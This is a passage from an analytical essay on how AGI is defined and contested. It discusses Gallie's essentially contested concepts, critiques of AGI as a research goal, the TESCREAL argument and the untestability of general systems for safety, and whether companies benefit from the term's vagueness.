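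The condition about an original example separates contested concepts from confused ones. Gallie imagined a critic who says the teams only think they are playing the same game, because one tries to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. He replied that they are playing the same game if each developed its style by imitating a team they all accept as the model. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, makes this condition central to his reading of Gallie, though he notes that other interpreters downplay or dismiss it.

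The human mind is the obvious model for AGI, but only some accounts of AGI use it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests of human intelligence, and Hassabis wants a system that can do what people can do. Legg and Hutter, however, do not treat human intelligence as the authority, and the systems the Charter describes could replace most workers without resembling a mind. At least some of the dispute therefore looks like Gallie's confused case, in which people use one name for several concepts. Separate names would resolve that part of the dispute, and Mann's "transformative AI" and Amodei's "powerful AI" are attempts to supply them.

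*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds several of Gallie's properties in AGI but leaves open whether there is a shared model. It predicts that evidence about what systems can do will not end the dispute on its own. As an example, it uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to apply six approaches to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the approach based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, the economic approach required evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth did not allow yes-or-no verdicts. Because one person chose and scored the definitions, the exercise only illustrates how the same evidence can lead to different verdicts.

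Evidence could still settle whether a particular system counts as AGI. A system that learned as efficiently as people, did most paid work without help, and still performed well after testers had spent months looking for weaknesses would satisfy nearly every definition, just as people who define democracy differently still agree on whether many countries are democracies. The disputes are hardest to resolve for systems that meet some definitions but not others, as current AI does.

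People who need an answer can also choose a definition for a particular use. Gallie mentions that disputants may decide to adopt a proposed meaning rather than keep disagreeing. Metaculus can resolve a question about AGI without settling what AGI is, just as a law can set adulthood at 18 without settling when a person becomes mature. The answer applies only to that use, so resolving the Metaculus question would not show that OpenAI had met its Charter's definition.

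This works well for a forecasting website, whose users can ignore a definition they dislike. It is harder when a definition triggers a regulation, because someone has to choose the definition and others must follow it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore recommends examining who wrote a definition, who stands to gain from it, who decides whether a system meets it and who may change it, questions that remain even when the wording is clear.

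### Whether the aim distorts research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that talk of AGI aggravates six problems:

- *Illusion of consensus*: people who use the same word assume that they share a goal.
- *Bad science*: vague goals make claims hard to refute, and researchers can present exploratory findings as if they had confirmed a prediction.
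- *Presumed neutrality*: researchers treat a choice about which abilities matter as purely technical. Universal intelligence is one of the paper's examples.
- *Goal lottery*: incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal that lacks scientific or social merit.
- *Generality debt*: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and performance that surprises people.
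- *Exclusion*: affected communities, experts from other fields and researchers without huge computing budgets have little say in the goals.

They recommend more specific goals, a wider variety of goals and approaches, and a larger role for people outside AI research in choosing them.

The projects counted in the 2020 survey ranged from a simulated mouse brain to an online market for AI programs, which supports the complaint about an illusion of consensus. But this range is also evidence that many approaches can coexist under the name AGI. Goertzel had promoted the term partly to make room for ambitious work in a field that mostly studied narrow problems, so at first it probably made AI research more varied. The complaint about exclusion is stronger when a few companies spend enormous sums on similar systems, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out. The aim therefore narrows research more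 when it takes up more of the field's money and computing power.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are less convincing about how much harm comes from AGI talk in particular. Chasing top scores on popular tests and publishing results that nobody can replicate are also problems in narrow AI. Their paper gives examples and reasons why AGI makes these problems worse, but it does not compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't.

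Defenders of the aim can reply that these are reasons to define AGI better. *Levels of AGI*, for example, separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an approach that keeps AGI as a goal and avoids the problems, but they think it would fall short for two reasons. People often want AGI as a goal because it gives the field a single vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. The words "general" and "intelligence" also encourage hype, however carefully researchers define them.

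If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal does not specify what anyone should build. OpenAI and DeepMind already state nearly the same purpose, and people disagree about what benefits humanity at least as much as they disagree about AGI. The recommendation to set specific goals is more useful, because laboratories would have to explain what they are building and for whom.

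Safety planning, such as the work by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, is another reason to keep some version of the concept. Researchers could use a different term, but they would still need to describe very capable, broadly useful AI, even if they thought nobody should build it.

### Ideology and testing

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher criticism, arguing that the ideas motivating much of the pursuit of AGI have roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which sought to improve the human population through selective breeding. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their claim that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes persist in the AGI movement. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers use talk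 of safety and benefiting humanity to evade accountability.

TESCREAL is their acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

In the 2020 survey, far more projects stated a humanitarian purpose than a transhumanist one. This is only weak evidence against Gebru and Torres's argument, because they think humanitarian language can hide other motives. Klein's hope that AGI would help bring about human immortality gives their argument some support. But people can want AGI without sharing any of these beliefs. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains Gebru and Torres's argument to general readers, acknowledges that not everyone working on AGI holds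 these beliefs.

The origins of an aim do not settle whether it is a good one. Someone who accepts the whole history of AGI as a goal could still want AGI in order to cure diseases, and opposing systems that harm marginalised groups does not require accepting that history. In deciding whether to pursue AGI, evidence about the effects of those systems matters more than evidence about who first wanted to build them.

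In their abstract, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". This argument does not depend on ideology. Engineers normally test a product for a particular job under standard operating conditions, but a system that its makers advertise for any environment has no such conditions. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building well-defined systems with a limited scope (Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*).

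One reply is that developers can define the conditions for each use. A hospital could test a general system on X-rays and use it only for those. Developers can also test for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, without listing every possible task. But these tests can't show that a system will be safe in situations nobody thought to examine. Calling an AGI safe is therefore a much stronger claim than calling it safe for a tested purpose, and Gebru and Torres are right to ask what evidence could support it.

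Abandoning the term would not solve this problem, because people already use chatbots for many tasks that their developers never tested. Although Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialisation, SAI might be even harder to test, because a system that can quickly learn new tasks may behave differently a month after passing its tests.

### Who benefits from the vagueness

People use the term AGI to attract money, staff and political support. Examples include Goertzel's search for funding and collaborators, Alibaba's statement to investors, and the businesses in the 2020 survey that used AGI only as a label.

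The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because it can seem more important than any other goal. It says, for example, that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed concern about AI's effect on the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so it is better to build data centres and hope that advanced AI will solve it.

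These cases show that appeals to AGI are common, but not that anyone keeps the term vague on purpose. The institute moves from the first claim to the second with little evidence. It says talk of an unstoppable race gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands", which is a guess about why they have not acted. It also exaggerates the claims it criticises. It writes that companies constantly describe AGI as "months or weeks away", but one of the two sources it cites for this is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which called GPT-4 an incomplete AGI and gave no such date. Later in the same chapter, it quotes a claim of "as little as two years".

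Fletcher and Khan describe company definitions of AGI as political instruments. OpenAI's Charter emphasizes paid work and Google's definition emphasizes cognitive tasks, and these choices affect what outsiders measure and which problems a company can postpone. Fletcher and Khan also suggest that the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft may have rewarded delay and ambiguity. Their account of the companies' incentives is reasonable, but a company can benefit from a definition even if nobody wrote it for that purpose.

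*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* states that AGI spread as "a marketing and fundraising banner" faster than it acquired testable content. This does not fit the early history very well, because the organisers of the first AGI workshop paid for it themselves, and Legg and Hutter published their formal measure only a year later. It fits the years after large companies adopted the term better.

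Another, more innocent explanation for the vagueness is that general ability is hard to define. Academics with no commercial stake disagree about the definition as much as companies do. Vagueness can also cause problems for a company, as OpenAI's trouble with the AGI clause in its Microsoft contract suggests.

Companies may not need the term "AGI" to raise money. Fortune observes that trillions of dollars are flowing into AI while the debate over AGI continues. In the 1980s, before the term existed, the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised broad advances in AI. The AI Now Institute cites this programme as a warning about ambitious promises, but it also shows that such promises can attract money without the term.

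Better evidence about motives would be an internal document in which a company rejected a clear definition because a vague one suited it. Even that would not show that the company was insincere about trying to build AGI, or that building it was a bad idea. Investors and regulators can protect themselves without settling the question of motive. Before giving a company money or special treatment, they can ask which definition it is using and who will check the result.
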